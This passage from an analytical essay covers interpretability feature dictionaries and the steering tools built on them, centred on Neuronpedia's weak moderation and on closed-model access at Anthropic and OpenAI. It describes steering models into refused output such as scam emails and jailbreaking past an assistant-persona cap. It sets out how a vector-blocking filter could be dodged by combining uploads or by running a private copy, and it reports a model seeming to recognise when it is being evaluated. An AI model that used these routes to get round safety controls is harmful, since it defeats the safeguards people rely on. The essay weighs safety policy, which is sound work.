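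### Neuronpedia's replacement labels

In autumn 2025 Neuronpedia produced its own labels for the 70B dictionary. It announced them "by popular demand" in *Llama 3.3 70B, Temporal Feature Analysis, Featured Research, gpt-oss-20b*, together with pages for individual features and an API that returned the most active features for any prompt. Neuronpedia also lets anyone download its labels, whereas Goodfire had offered its own only through its service. Neuronpedia added steering on 22 November. By the time Goodfire deprecated Ember about three months later, Neuronpedia had supplied much of what the 70B file lacked.

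Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap Google model, wrote many of the labels. It received lists of the tokens on which a feature was most active and the tokens that came next, and had to describe what the feature detected or predicted. This is a step towards the effect-based labels that Goodfire recommended in 2024.

The labels are uneven in quality. Feature 65,512 is labelled "with this landfill", but the words it promotes most include "customer", "promises", "company", "representatives" and "unwilling", so it looks more like a feature for complaints about bad service. For feature 29,834, Neuronpedia displays the labelling model's working notes, beginning with a restatement of the task. A user who searches by label will miss features like these. But users can also enter a text to see which features respond to it, and can request a new label from Claude Haiku 4.5.

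The labels can be used to look for features that Goodfire failed to remove. On Neuronpedia, the label for feature 45,026 consists of the names of two websites, one for a video-processing program and one for pornography. Goodfire filtered explicit material on Ember, so this may be an oversight. It may equally be a feature for video websites in general, and the label is weak evidence because the labelling model also mistook customer complaints for a landfill.

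Neuronpedia worked from Goodfire's published file, so it could not restore any vectors missing from that file. If Goodfire blanked the encoder rows, the deleted features should never activate and their Neuronpedia pages should be empty. The pages for features 978, 44478 and 44875 are empty in this way, with no labels and no known activations.

An empty page could also belong to a dead or very rare feature. Neuronpedia ran only 10,000 prompts of 128 tokens each, or 1.28 million tokens. A feature that activates on one token in a million, independently each time, has a chance of about

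e^(−1.28) ≈ 0.28

of never appearing in such a sample. An ordinary entry is easy to tell from these: feature 65,512 was active on 0.142% of tokens, which comes to about 1,800. Three empty pages don't establish what share of the dictionary is empty, and some may be dead features that Goodfire never touched.

The words a feature promotes could help distinguish between the two explanations. Neuronpedia calculates them from the feature's vector and the model's output layer, without using activations. A dead feature with an intact vector would still promote some words over others, while a vector of zeros would give every word the same score. Neuronpedia hides the details of features that have no activations unless the visitor asks to see them, but anyone with the file and the model can do the calculation themselves.

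### Were the models too weak to matter?

Goodfire's argument that the open models of 2024 were too weak to matter for biological risks has held up for these files. Steering can make a model produce text it would normally refuse to write, but it can't supply knowledge that the weights lack, and Llama 3.3 70B's weights haven't changed. The alternatives have improved so much that *AuditBench* describes it as a "comparably small base model". Someone who wanted dangerous biological advice from an open-weight model in late 2026 would have little reason to choose this one, whatever features came with it.

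Even with a much stronger model, showing that a dictionary made a biological attack more likely would require evidence both that AI advice helps novices do laboratory work they couldn't otherwise do, and that steering the model gives them more of that help than the same model does without steering. A trial that compares novices who have an AI model with novices who have only a search engine tests only the first. A trial that measured the dictionary's effect would have to give every novice the same model and let only some of them steer it.

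Goodfire's reason was less convincing for persuasion. Writing a persuasive message takes far less specialised knowledge than making a pathogen. The dictionary probably added little here too, but mainly because a user could already get fluent arguments for almost any audience by asking a model like Llama 3.3.

The file contains only numbers, so it doesn't itself expose anyone to unpleasant text. People can see such text only when someone runs the model on a collection of conversations and displays the passages that activate each feature, as Neuronpedia did. If Goodfire removed features mainly to spare people that text, the removal may have helped mostly on another organisation's website, by keeping some of the worst passages off its pages.

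Goodfire's argument about the weakness of Llama 3.3 did not hold for long as a general rule for publishing dictionaries. On 20 January 2025, ten days after Goodfire released the files, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a reasoning model far stronger than Llama 3.3 in mathematics and science. Goodfire's Hugging Face page includes a dictionary for R1, last updated in April 2025, and one from August for gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. That argument could not justify either release, since both were for different, newer models.

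## Neuronpedia: a public feature explorer with little moderation

Goodfire had removed features from its dictionary before Neuronpedia relabelled it, but Neuronpedia has not announced any removals of its own. According to Neuronpedia's *Introduction*, the site puts new interpretability research online so that anyone can use it right away, for free and without a graphics card. Visitors can look up features for suicide or illegal acts the same way they look up features for cats, and no published rule stops them from steering with those features.

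### What the site offers

Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started Neuronpedia in summer 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2 Small. In *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, Lin (2025) recalls that an early version was a role-playing game in which players wrote more than 10,000 explanations of neurons, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. In early 2024 Lin dropped the game and turned the site into a set of tools for researchers. By November 2026 Neuronpedia held more than five terabytes of data, and visitors could search 50 million features and other vectors. It covered models from GPT-2 Small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and its funders included Anthropic.

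Each feature has its own page, which normally shows the texts that activate the feature most strongly, one or more labels, the words the feature promotes and suppresses, and a box where visitors can test it on their own text, according to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*. Visitors can also vote on labels, write new ones, leave comments and collect features in lists. Adding a few characters to the page's address returns the same information in a machine-readable format.

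Neuronpedia has two main kinds of search. Label search uses an OpenAI model to turn the query into 256 numbers that represent its meaning, then looks for labels with similar numbers, so a search for "cat" also finds "feline" and "tabby". The other kind is the search by text described earlier. Visitors can sort its results by particular tokens or limit them to chosen layers.

A visitor steers a model by choosing features, setting a strength for each with a slider and sending a message. The site shows the ordinary reply beside the steered one. Developers can do the same from their own code, using separate API endpoints for chat and text completion. *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, a worked example of steering Llama 3.1 8B, began with a search for Eiffel Tower features on Neuronpedia. The search found candidates in every layer the chosen dictionaries covered, from layer 3 to layer 27.

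### Three ways to apply a vector

Users can choose between three steering methods. In the formulas below, x is the activation, s is the strength and v is the feature's vector, scaled to length 1. The default, simple addition, is the operation from the earlier toy example:

x̃ = x + s v

The other two methods depend on how much of v the activation already contains. That amount is c = x · v, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results. For x = (3, 1) and the scam-email vector v = (0.6, 0.8), c = 3 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.6.

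Orthogonal decomposition splits the activation into a part along v and a remainder. It multiplies the part along v by the strength and leaves the remainder alone:

x̃ = (x − c v) + s c v = x + (s − 1) c v

A strength of 1 changes nothing. A strength of 0 removes the scam-email component, which gives (1.44, −1.08), and a strength of 2 doubles it, which gives (4.56, 3.08). Unlike simple addition, this method can't introduce a concept that is absent from the activation, because multiplying has no effect when c is zero.

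The projection cap sets a limit on c. It comes from *The Assistant Axis* (2026), which gives the formula for a lower limit τ:

x̃ = x − v min(c − τ, 0)

If c is above τ, the minimum is zero and the activation doesn't change. If c is below τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise c to τ. Replacing min with max turns the lower limit into an upper one. An upper limit of 1 subtracts 1.6 times v from the toy activation, which becomes (2.04, −0.28). An upper limit of 3 would leave it unchanged. Neuronpedia's documentation describes an upper limit, but a user can get a lower limit by reversing the vector and the sign of the limit.

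*The Assistant Axis* used the cap as a defence. The axis is a direction along which a model moves between its usual helpful persona and other characters. Prompts that told three open-weight models to play a harmful character produced harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time. Limiting how far activations could drift from the assistant end reduced harmful responses by nearly 60% without lowering performance on four benchmarks. In Llama 3.3 70B, the cap was applied to 16 of the 80 layers at once.

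Steering in the opposite direction made the jailbreaks slightly more successful, until the generated text deteriorated. Anyone who releases a vector for this kind of defence therefore also gives others what they need to steer the model the opposite way.

### What the rules cover

Neuronpedia's *Privacy Policy & Terms of Use*, last updated on 13 January 2025, has two main rules. Users must not do anything illegal, and they can expect a ban if they abuse other users. Neuronpedia adds that it isn't sure how anyone could use the site to break the law. The terms do not mention harmful features, jailbreaks or what people may generate by steering. A user who steered a model into writing a scam email would presumably break the first rule by sending it, but probably not by only reading it.

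The technical limits are not aimed at harmful content either. Neuronpedia allows 240 steering requests an hour, far more than a person needs to extract one set of forbidden instructions. The limit is a bigger problem for systematic research, since steering with 10,000 features once each would take almost 42 hours. It seems to exist mainly to save computing power. *Introducing* (Lin, 2026) lists being able to raise Neuronpedia's rate limits as one benefit of a faster engine for running the site's models.

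Users need an account to upload a custom vector, but the account does little to identify them. They sign in through GitHub, Apple or Google, and Neuronpedia suggests in its terms that anyone who feels paranoid use a throwaway GitHub account.

Steering also works only for models that Neuronpedia runs on a server. In November 2025, Neuronpedia published features for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B from a study of "misaligned persona" features, but announced steering only for the Llama model. It gave no safety reason for the difference, which is more likely due to cost because each model needs its own server.

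One feature in the Llama set has the label "suicide and death". At a user's request, GPT-5 later wrote a second label, describing the feature as responding to language about self-harm, especially first-person intent and discussion of methods. Neuronpedia shows both labels on a public page. The feature is in layer 7, one of the layers for which Neuronpedia had announced steering. On another public page, Neuronpedia labels a feature of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight Google model, "harmful, unethical, illegal content".

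A thorough filter on labels would have caught both features. It is less clear whether Neuronpedia filters anything else. Its terms and steering documentation don't mention screening searches, example texts or replies, whereas Goodfire listed its filters openly. But Neuronpedia could run a filter without announcing it. Reading the public code would show whether the standard version includes one, although the live site could use private settings.

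Neuronpedia has used at least one content warning. In January 2026 it launched a demonstration of the Assistant Axis, credited to Lu et al. (2026) in *Assistant Axis*, that shows a capped Llama 3.3 70B alongside an uncapped one. The demonstration offers a free chat and several ready-made conversations, including one about tax fraud and one that refers to self-harm. In *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues (2026) advised sensitive readers to avoid the self-harm conversation. They also encouraged visitors to red-team the capped model and share the results.

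### What moderating an explorer could mean

The mildest measure would be to blur a feature's example texts until the visitor clicks on them. This reduces exposure but not misuse. Templeton and colleagues similarly moved their hate and bias examples to an appendix with a warning. Neuronpedia would have to blur the texts for features on every topic, because a button on its home page takes visitors to a random feature. Hiding the texts completely would also mean removing them from the data version of each page.

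Hiding labels makes features harder to find by name, which is a small obstacle to misuse. It reduces exposure only a little, because a label is usually a few neutral words. Users could still search by text, and the words a feature promotes can also reveal its subject. For the Gemma feature, those words begin with "harmful", "unethical" and "illegal", so Neuronpedia would have to hide that list too and stop visitors from requesting new labels. Labels are also cheap to replace in bulk. EleutherAI, a research group that develops open models and tools, estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Llama 3.1 would cost $1,300 in API calls, less than a tenth of a cent each. Goodfire published its dictionaries without labels, but did not present this as a safety measure.

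Blocking certain searches would also mainly hinder misuse, by making useful features harder to find. The closest existing example is Goodfire's filter on what users typed into its service. A list of banned words would work badly on Neuronpedia because a label search also finds related terms, so a user could try a synonym. The site could instead compare the meaning of each query with a set of banned topics. Searching by text is harder to moderate. A researcher looking for the features behind a refusal would naturally enter a request that the model refuses, and a filter could not distinguish the researcher from someone who wanted the answer.

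Neuronpedia could also leave a feature's page online but disable steering with it, which would address misuse and leave exposure as it was. Goodfire went further on Ember by removing such features altogether, and the view-only browsers for closed models offer no steering at all. On Neuronpedia, a user could copy the blocked vector from the published dictionary and upload it as a custom one. To prevent this, the site would have to compare each uploaded vector u with the blocked vectors, for example by the cosine of the angle between them:

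cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

A cosine of 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. Suppose the site blocks (0.6, 0.8) and rejects any upload with a cosine above 0.9. A user could upload (1, 0) and (0, 1), whose cosines are only 0.6 and 0.8. Adding them with weights of 3 and 4, as in the Ember example, gives (3, 4), which has a cosine of 1 with the blocked vector. So the site would need to check the weighted sum of everything a user adds. Even this check could miss someone who steers at a different layer, where the same concept may have a different vector. The Eiffel Tower search suggests that a concept is often available at many layers.

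Screening replies, as Goodfire did on Ember, would address misuse directly and protect people who open links to others' steered conversations, but it wouldn't affect the example texts on feature pages. Neuronpedia shows steered and unsteered replies side by side, so a classifier could check both and flag cases where only the steered reply was harmful. The site could then show the researcher a flagged reply but refuse to create a public link to it. This would disrupt research less than blocking the reply, but it wouldn't prevent deliberate misuse by the person steering.

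Neuronpedia already stores much of the data it would need to detect repeated misuse. It saves the results of searches and steering so that pages load faster, but it doesn't save one-off tests of a feature on a visitor's own text. Other visitors can't browse the saved results unless the user shares a link. Neuronpedia's terms do not mention reviewing these records for harmful use.

### Why these measures would stop at the site's edge

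On 31 March 2025 Lin published the site's code and more than four terabytes of data. The data covered 11 models and included over 60 million features and other concepts, 50 million explanations and 3 billion activations. Decode, the organisation behind Neuronpedia, describes both the code and the data as MIT-licensed, which lets others copy, change and redistribute them. If Neuronpedia hid a feature's labels and examples, people with an earlier copy could legally republish them.

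They could also run their own version of the site. The project's instructions, reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms, explain how to build the website, import the data for a chosen dictionary and start a local server for testing and steering. Importing one dictionary's data can take up to an hour, and the instructions recommend at least 16 GB of memory. If the example texts were missing from the data, a program could generate new ones by running the model on a public collection of text. According to the instructions, this takes between 30 minutes and a few hours, depending on the hardware and model size.

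A private copy bypasses each kind of moderation. The exported data includes the hidden labels and examples, and searches run through the owner's software. A local server lets the owner steer with any vector and read every reply. Neuronpedia could omit sensitive features from future exports, but this would help only with dictionaries it had not yet released, and only if their creators did not publish the same vectors elsewhere.

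The site can still withhold computing power, which matters for Llama 3.3 70B but hardly at all for GPT-2 Small. In August 2026 Lin also released the engine that runs Neuronpedia's models. When running DeepSeek-V4-Flash, it processes over 40 times as much text as a widely used alternative. It comes with a tool that recommends the smallest suitable hardware for a given model. People still have to buy or rent that hardware, but they need less help from Neuronpedia to use it.

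### The case for openness

Lin's main argument for publishing the code was that outside researchers could add tools without waiting for Neuronpedia's small team. Lin also argued that interpretability might make advanced AI safer, and that even a 0.01% better chance of a good outcome would be worth a great deal. By the same reasoning, a 0.01% higher chance of disaster would also matter a great deal, so the argument supports openness only if the benefits are likely to outweigh the harms.

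Neuronpedia's public access lets other people check a result. A researcher can share a link to a steered conversation, and a reader can open it, inspect the features and try a different strength. Using the same random seed gives the same output. If Neuronpedia closed as Ember did, someone else could host the code and data, though the larger models would be expensive to run.

Openness also helps people find bad labels, including those that a safety filter would rely on. The Gemma feature labelled "harmful, unethical, illegal content" has a second label, which GPT-5 mini generated at a user's request and which describes text about safety restrictions, content policies and refusals to produce harmful material. If the second label is right, a topic filter that relied on the first could remove a feature involved in refusals, which is also a risk on Ember.

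A visitor could test this by running the feature on two passages, one that describes a crime without any refusal and one that politely explains which topics an assistant won't discuss. If the feature activated only on the second, that would support the newer label. The visitor could then use steering to see whether the feature makes refusals more or less likely, which neither label establishes. If Neuronpedia had hidden the feature, outsiders could not run these tests on the site.

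Safety researchers often need such features. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) found that steering was a promising way to make models safer but reduced their capabilities. The researchers wanted to understand this trade-off before anyone relied on the method, and studying it would require access to features involved in refusing harmful requests. Lin's team adapted the steering page into a prototype for red-teaming and suggested extending it to deception and violence.

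The jailbreak results in *The Assistant Axis* also suggest that steering on Neuronpedia adds little to what people can already do. The paper's jailbreak prompts produced harmful answers in most cases without any steering, and anyone who can message an open-weight model can use similar prompts. Steering the model away from its assistant persona raised the success rate only slightly. However, success rates were already as high as 89%, which left limited room for an increase, and another vector might have a stronger effect. The results are also weak evidence about future models that resist such prompts better.

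Neuronpedia could blur offensive examples until a visitor clicks on them, without losing any of these benefits. Researchers could still share links, correct labels, steer with the features and download the data.

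## Anthropic and OpenAI: features of models nobody else can run

Neuronpedia can run Llama and Gemma because Meta and Google let anyone download them. Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the weights of Claude and GPT-4. In 2024, both companies reported finding millions of features in these models. Anthropic could publish the number and description of a feature for biological weapons at little risk, because readers had no copy of Claude to steer with it. For the same reason, other researchers can't repeat the experiments.

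### The Claude 3 Sonnet browser

Templeton and colleagues presented their Claude 3 Sonnet features on a web page in May 2024. Readers could click on a feature's number to see more of the passages that activated it, and use an interactive map to explore features with similar vectors. The passages came from The Pile and Common Crawl, two standard research collections, so showing them revealed none of Anthropic's internal training dataset.

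An appendix gives the numbers and short descriptions of about 90 features that might matter for safety. The descriptions include people hiding their intentions until the right moment, instructions for making illegal drugs, and steps in building a nuclear weapon. Goodfire's filter would presumably have removed many of these features. Anthropic published them with only a warning to readers.

Templeton and colleagues left out the link to one feature's examples because they were "rather unpleasant". This was the general feature that contributed most to Claude's refusal to explain how to make methamphetamine. But the appendix includes a feature, number 954,062 in the smallest dictionary, whose description also mentions drugs, credit-card theft and abuse. If this is the same feature, readers could find it anyway, and leaving out the link only kept them from opening it without warning.

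Anthropic withheld the weights of both Claude 3 Sonnet and the dictionaries. It also left out the model's size and the units on some plots. Templeton and colleagues explain that the model is proprietary "for both safety and competitive reasons", but they don't give a separate reason for withholding the dictionaries.

Competition is probably a better explanation than safety for withholding the dictionaries. Their vectors can't steer anything without the model, but each has as many entries as the model's activations, so publishing even one would have revealed the model's width, a useful clue to its size. Safety would matter more if someone stole Claude's weights, because a published dictionary would save the thief some work. Withholding the vectors also prevented some harmless research that doesn't require access to Claude, such as measuring how similar any two features are.

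Templeton and colleagues counted a feature as dead if it never activated on a sample of 10 million tokens. By this test, about 65% of the 34 million features in the largest dictionary were dead, which leaves around 12 million.

### Golden Gate Claude

The same week, Anthropic let the public talk to Golden Gate Claude, a steered version of Claude 3 Sonnet with its feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up. Visitors to claude.ai could start a conversation with it by clicking a bridge icon. Anthropic wrote that if someone asked the model how to spend $10, it would recommend driving across the bridge and paying the toll. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison (2024) asked it for names for a pet pelican, and its first suggestion was "Golden Gate".

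The demo stayed online for 24 hours. Anthropic wanted people to see the effect of its interpretability research, and warned that the model might behave in unexpected or jarring ways. It mentioned that the same technique could change features related to criminal activity or deception, but visitors couldn't try this because Anthropic had chosen the feature and they controlled only what they typed. This kept the risk of misuse low, but researchers could learn from the demo only how one harmless feature affected conversations.

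### The Beta Steering API

Anthropic offered selected developers more control through its Beta Steering API. On the application form, Anthropic said it couldn't accept everyone and asked applicants to explain who they were and how they would use the API. Successful applicants could steer with a subset of Claude's features. They would also get documentation, example code and, if there was enough demand, a Slack channel for talking to Anthropic's team and other testers. Anthropic did not say on the form which features it would include, or how many.

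Applicants had to agree not to use the API in production systems or customer-facing apps, and not to try to use steering to cause harm or bypass Claude's ethical training. Anthropic could monitor what they submitted and revoke their access at any time for any reason, much as Goodfire could on Ember. Anthropic could also change or discontinue the API.

The form made no exception for safety research. Templeton and colleagues had used steering to make Claude write a scam email, which its training normally prevented. An outside tester who tried to reproduce this result would have broken the agreement, at least on a plain reading.

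Limiting testers to a subset of features restricts them much more on a closed model than on an open one. Someone with the weights can replace a missing feature by averaging activations over example texts. The form offered testers steering but no activations, so they could only have combined the features they were allowed to use.

In the earlier toy example, suppose the API offers only feature 1, with the vector (1, 0). Starting from (3, 1), a tester can reach (3 + a, 1) for any number a. The tester can't reach (6, 5), the activation for a scam email. The closest they can get is (6, 1).

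In general, m features can produce directions in at most m dimensions. If activations have d entries, then on average only a fraction m/d of a random direction's squared length lies within reach. Anthropic has not published Claude's width, but with 100 features and the 8,192 entries of Llama 3.3 70B the fraction would be

100 / 8,192 ≈ 0.012

or about 1.2%. Harmful concepts aren't random directions, and a tester with closely related features could do much better. Still, Anthropic had an easier task than Goodfire. Goodfire had to find every harmful feature in a dictionary, while Anthropic only had to pick some features that it considered safe.

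It is unclear what became of the API. Anthropic does not seem to have announced either a general release or a closure.

### OpenAI's GPT-4 viewer

On 6 June 2024, about two weeks after Anthropic published its results, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* announced a dictionary of 16 million features for GPT-4. OpenAI released a viewer showing passages that activate features of GPT-4 and of GPT-2 small, a much older open model. But it published dictionary weights only for GPT-2 small, along with code for using them. OpenAI gave no reason in the announcement for withholding GPT-4's dictionary, and it offered no way to steer GPT-4.

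| | Claude 3 Sonnet | GPT-4 | GPT-2 small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Withheld | Withheld | Public |
| Dictionary weights | Withheld | Withheld | Public |
| Example texts | Public browser | Public viewer | Public viewer |
| Steering | One feature for 24 hours; a subset by application | Not offered | Open to anyone with the files |

The viewer had a button that showed a random feature. Willison came across feature 5140, which seemed to combine God's approval with telling a doctor about prescriptions. OpenAI acknowledged that many features were hard to interpret and that it had no good way to check the interpretations. A visitor could notice an odd combination like the one in feature 5140, but would have had to turn the feature up or down to find out what it did in GPT-4.

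OpenAI was more open about its method. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how to train such a dictionary on any language model. They dropped the penalty on the size of the entries of h and used a simple rule that keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero:

h = TopK(W_enc (x − b))

Here b is a learned offset. If k is 32, at most 32 features are active on each token. Two other changes to the training left only 7% of the GPT-4 features dead, by the same test that Anthropic used. The GPT-4 dictionary therefore had about 15 million live features, more than Anthropic's, although it was half the size. It still missed so much that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4's activations with the dictionary's reconstruction, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

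Gao and colleagues also looked for features relevant to safety in a GPT-2 small dictionary with 131,072 features. They quickly found some for profanity and child sexual content, and setting the profanity feature to negative values made the model swear much less. OpenAI's public release included dictionaries of this size, and the company announced no redactions. So OpenAI apparently based its restrictions on the model rather than on the topic of each feature, as Goodfire had.

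### What a feature number is worth

Templeton and colleagues described a Claude feature that activates on text about gender disparities in professions, number 24442848 in the largest dictionary. Five months later Anthropic used the feature in a study of social bias. *Appendix to “Evaluating Feature Steering”* (Durmus, 2024) lists it under the same number with the label "Gender bias awareness".

The number is only the position of a column in the decoder matrix, W_dec. A reader can use it to connect the two publications and look up the example texts. To steer with the feature, they would need the column itself and a copy of Claude. The number wouldn't help with a newly trained dictionary either, because that dictionary would probably have an unrelated feature in the same position.

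If a model is open, a feature's number can be enough to let readers test its label. Neuronpedia has a page for feature 8888 in a public dictionary that Joseph Bloom trained for layer 4 of GPT-2 small. The feature's label is "phrases related to graphical user interfaces (GUI)". Anyone can download the model and the dictionary, run a text as far as layer 4, and read column 8888 of the decoder matrix to get the vector v. They can then add any multiple of v to the activation and run the remaining layers. GPT-2 small runs on an ordinary computer, so a reader could do all this in an afternoon.

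A feature number identifies a vector only if the dictionary is also named. Neuronpedia also hosts one of OpenAI's dictionaries for layer 4 of GPT-2 small, which has 131,072 features and takes its activations from a different point in the layer. Feature 8888 in that dictionary is a different vector. Neuronpedia gives the file name and the exact point in the model, so a reader can tell which vector to load, but there is no public file for feature 5140 of GPT-4.

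A researcher with an open model might not need a feature number. Templeton and colleagues could match two features, including the gender-bias feature, with vectors built from example texts. A researcher could try building such a vector for Llama, though the results might not apply to Claude.

### The October 2024 bias study

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested whether steering could reduce social bias in Claude 3 Sonnet and what else it would change. The researchers chose 29 features related to subjects such as age, gender, political ideology and neutrality, and steered with each at nine strengths between −20 and 20.

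They measured general ability with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. They measured nine kinds of social bias with the BBQ benchmark, and political leanings with multiple-choice questions on abortion and immigration. They sampled ten answers to every question.

Steering any of the 29 features at strengths between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on general ability, but accuracy dropped sharply outside that range. In an example from Durmus, Claude had to complete a sentence beginning "I asked the nurse a question, and". Without steering, it offered several endings, some with "he" and some with "she". With the gender-bias feature at 5, it used "she" and remarked that women had historically dominated nursing. At 12, it switched from the nurse to elementary school teachers.

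This feature's label did not predict its effects well. Raising the feature from −5 to 5 increased the gender-bias score by 10%, although "awareness" of bias might sound protective. Anthropic suggested that the model may have emphasised gender so much that the benchmark counted its answers as more biased. The age-bias score also rose, by 13%, even though the feature doesn't necessarily activate on text about age bias.

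The political features had stronger effects. Over the same range, a feature for opposition to abortion increased the share of anti-abortion answers by 50 percentage points, and one for left-wing ideologies reduced it by 47. The abortion feature also increased the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 points, whereas a feature specifically about immigrants taking jobs changed it by only 3.9. Anyone filtering features by label would have wrongly expected the immigration feature to have the larger effect on these answers.

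Two features related to neutrality and multiple perspectives tended to reduce bias in all nine BBQ categories. At a steering strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature lowered the overall bias score by about 3%, age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7%, without reducing accuracy on the benchmark.

Anthropic also compared steering with ordinary prompts that told Claude what political views to hold. Across five prompts about abortion, the share of anti-abortion answers ranged from 12.8% to 83.0%. These prompts also had a side effect, shifting the share of anti-immigration answers between 16.3% and 51.45%. Durmus prints the full prompts, so anyone with ordinary access to Claude 3 Sonnet could have repeated this part of the study, but only Anthropic could repeat the steering.

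### Can outsiders check the results?

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) reports that its authors know of no closed model whose internal states are available to researchers. Outsiders can study what such a model writes, but they can't test a claim about one of its features or check whether a different set of 29 features would have given a different result.

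The bias study leaves unclear exactly how Anthropic steered the model, which a rerun would settle. Anthropic describes steering as adding a constant in the feature's direction, and treats a strength of 0 as the unsteered model. But for the exact method it refers readers to Templeton and colleagues, who set the feature to a chosen value, so that a strength of 0 switches the feature off.

In the toy example, x is (3, 1) and the scam-email feature is active at 1. Adding nothing leaves (3, 1) unchanged, while setting the feature to 0 gives

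(3, 1) − (0.6, 0.8) = (2.4, 0.2)

The methods give the same result at zero only when the feature is already inactive. Most features are inactive on most tokens, so the difference may be small here, but readers can't check whether it is.

The measurements were also noisy. If Claude would choose an answer half the time, an estimate from ten samples has a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 10) ≈ 0.16

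or 16 percentage points for that question. Averaging over many questions makes this much smaller. Anthropic could have avoided the noise by reading the probability of each answer directly from the model, but said that this would have taken significant engineering effort. Researchers with an open model can read these probabilities themselves.

Developers can answer part of the objection by releasing their methods for open models, as OpenAI did with GPT-2 small. Anthropic did the same in May 2026 with natural language autoencoders (NLAs), which describe activations in ordinary sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two extra copies of a model, one to turn an activation into text and the other to turn that text back into an activation. They reward both copies when the reconstructed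 activation is close to the original.

Anthropic published its NLA code, along with trained NLAs for several open models and a demonstration on Neuronpedia. It could hardly have released its NLAs for Claude without giving away the model, because each contains two modified copies of Claude. An SAE, by contrast, is a separate network that a company can publish without releasing the model itself.

Outsiders can use the open versions to learn how often NLAs make things up, which Anthropic acknowledges they sometimes do, but not to check what Anthropic found in Claude. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, according to the NLAs, Claude was aware of being evaluated on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirmed their case studies with independent methods, but the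 people applying them had access to Claude that outsiders lack.

Publishing unflattering results also counts in Anthropic's favour. The bias study called its findings mixed, reported the side effects and found that prompting worked about as well in some respects. This makes deliberate cherry-picking less likely, but it does little to rule out honest mistakes, which are probably more common.

Developers also have a security reason for not handing out activations. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns that activations and gradients can help someone reconstruct parts of a model. The simplest case is a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix W. If the input (1, 0) produces (2, 5) and the input (0, 1) produces (1, 3), these outputs are the two columns of W. Anyone who has seen both can calculate the output for (3, 1) without the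 model:

3 × (2, 5) + 1 × (1, 3) = (7, 18)

Recovering the weights of a layer with 8,192 inputs would take 8,192 suitable examples. Most of a language model is more complicated than such a layer, so recovering all of its weights would be far harder. *Expanding External Access* recommends reducing the risk by keeping the weights on the developer's servers and giving evaluators an API, or by having evaluators work on site. The first option is a form of remote execution, which the National Deep Inference Fabric provides for research.

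### Offers of outside access since 2025

*Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026) described outside access to model internals as "currently highly limited" and dependent on the developer's discretion. Later that year, in a pilot, Anthropic let groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, analyse roughly 250,000 conversations with Claude through a privacy-preserving tool. The pilot covered how people used Claude and did not involve its activations.

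The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, then said they would welcome outside evaluators inside their companies. *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026) reports that the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton backed a letter listing conditions in response. In October 2026 Anthropic gave METR researchers employee-level access to internal systems (Abdullahi, 2026, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access*). It is unclear whether this access lets them read the models' activations or steer the models.

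Working on site doesn't guarantee outside investigators access to interpretability tools. METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating a security incident, and they worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts of what the AI agents had written, according to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026).

Researchers could check the October 2024 study with much less access than an employee has. They would need to send a prompt, a feature number and a strength, and get Claude's answer back. No activations would have to leave Anthropic's servers. The Beta Steering API was designed for roughly this kind of use, so Anthropic could have invited a few outside groups to repeat the study with the same 29 features. Those groups would still have had to trust that the server was steering with the feature they requested.

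## The National Deep Inference Fabric: running experiments on someone else's copy

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) gives outside researchers much broader access than Anthropic's Beta Steering API offered, but only to models whose weights are already public. Users can read and change activations throughout a model while the weights stay on NDIF's machines. Northeastern University runs the service with money from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). Researchers write experiments with a free Python library called NNsight.

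Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues built NDIF because most interpretability research used small models. Their 2024 paper, *NNsight and NDIF*, surveyed 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, where guessing gets 25%. In 2024 the median open model released was about ten times as large as the median model studied, up from 2.7 times in 2019 and 2020. Hardware explains part of the gap, since a model with 530 billion parameters needs about a terabyte of graphics memory just to run.

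### Turning "truth" into "lie"

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues demonstrate the system on Llama 3.1 8B with the prompt "The truth is the". Without any changes, the model continues with "truth". When their code sets three neurons in layer 16 to a value of 10 at the last token, the model continues with "lie".

A neuron here is one entry of a long vector that each layer computes partway through its work. The layer multiplies this vector by a matrix and adds the result to the token's activation. If neuron i had the value n_i and w_i is its column of the matrix, setting the neuron to 10 changes the activation by

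(10 − n_i) w_i

The example has the same form as the earlier formula for steering with a dictionary feature, (z − h_i) v_i. It is therefore a kind of steering that needs no dictionary, because its vectors are columns of the model's own matrix.

In the original design, NNsight recorded the user's code as an "intervention graph", a network of operations and the values that pass between them. The model's own computation can be written as a graph too, which lets the server join the two. A getter is a link that carries a value from the model into the user's graph, and a setter is a link that carries a value back. The example works like this:

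1. A getter takes the vector of neurons in layer 16.
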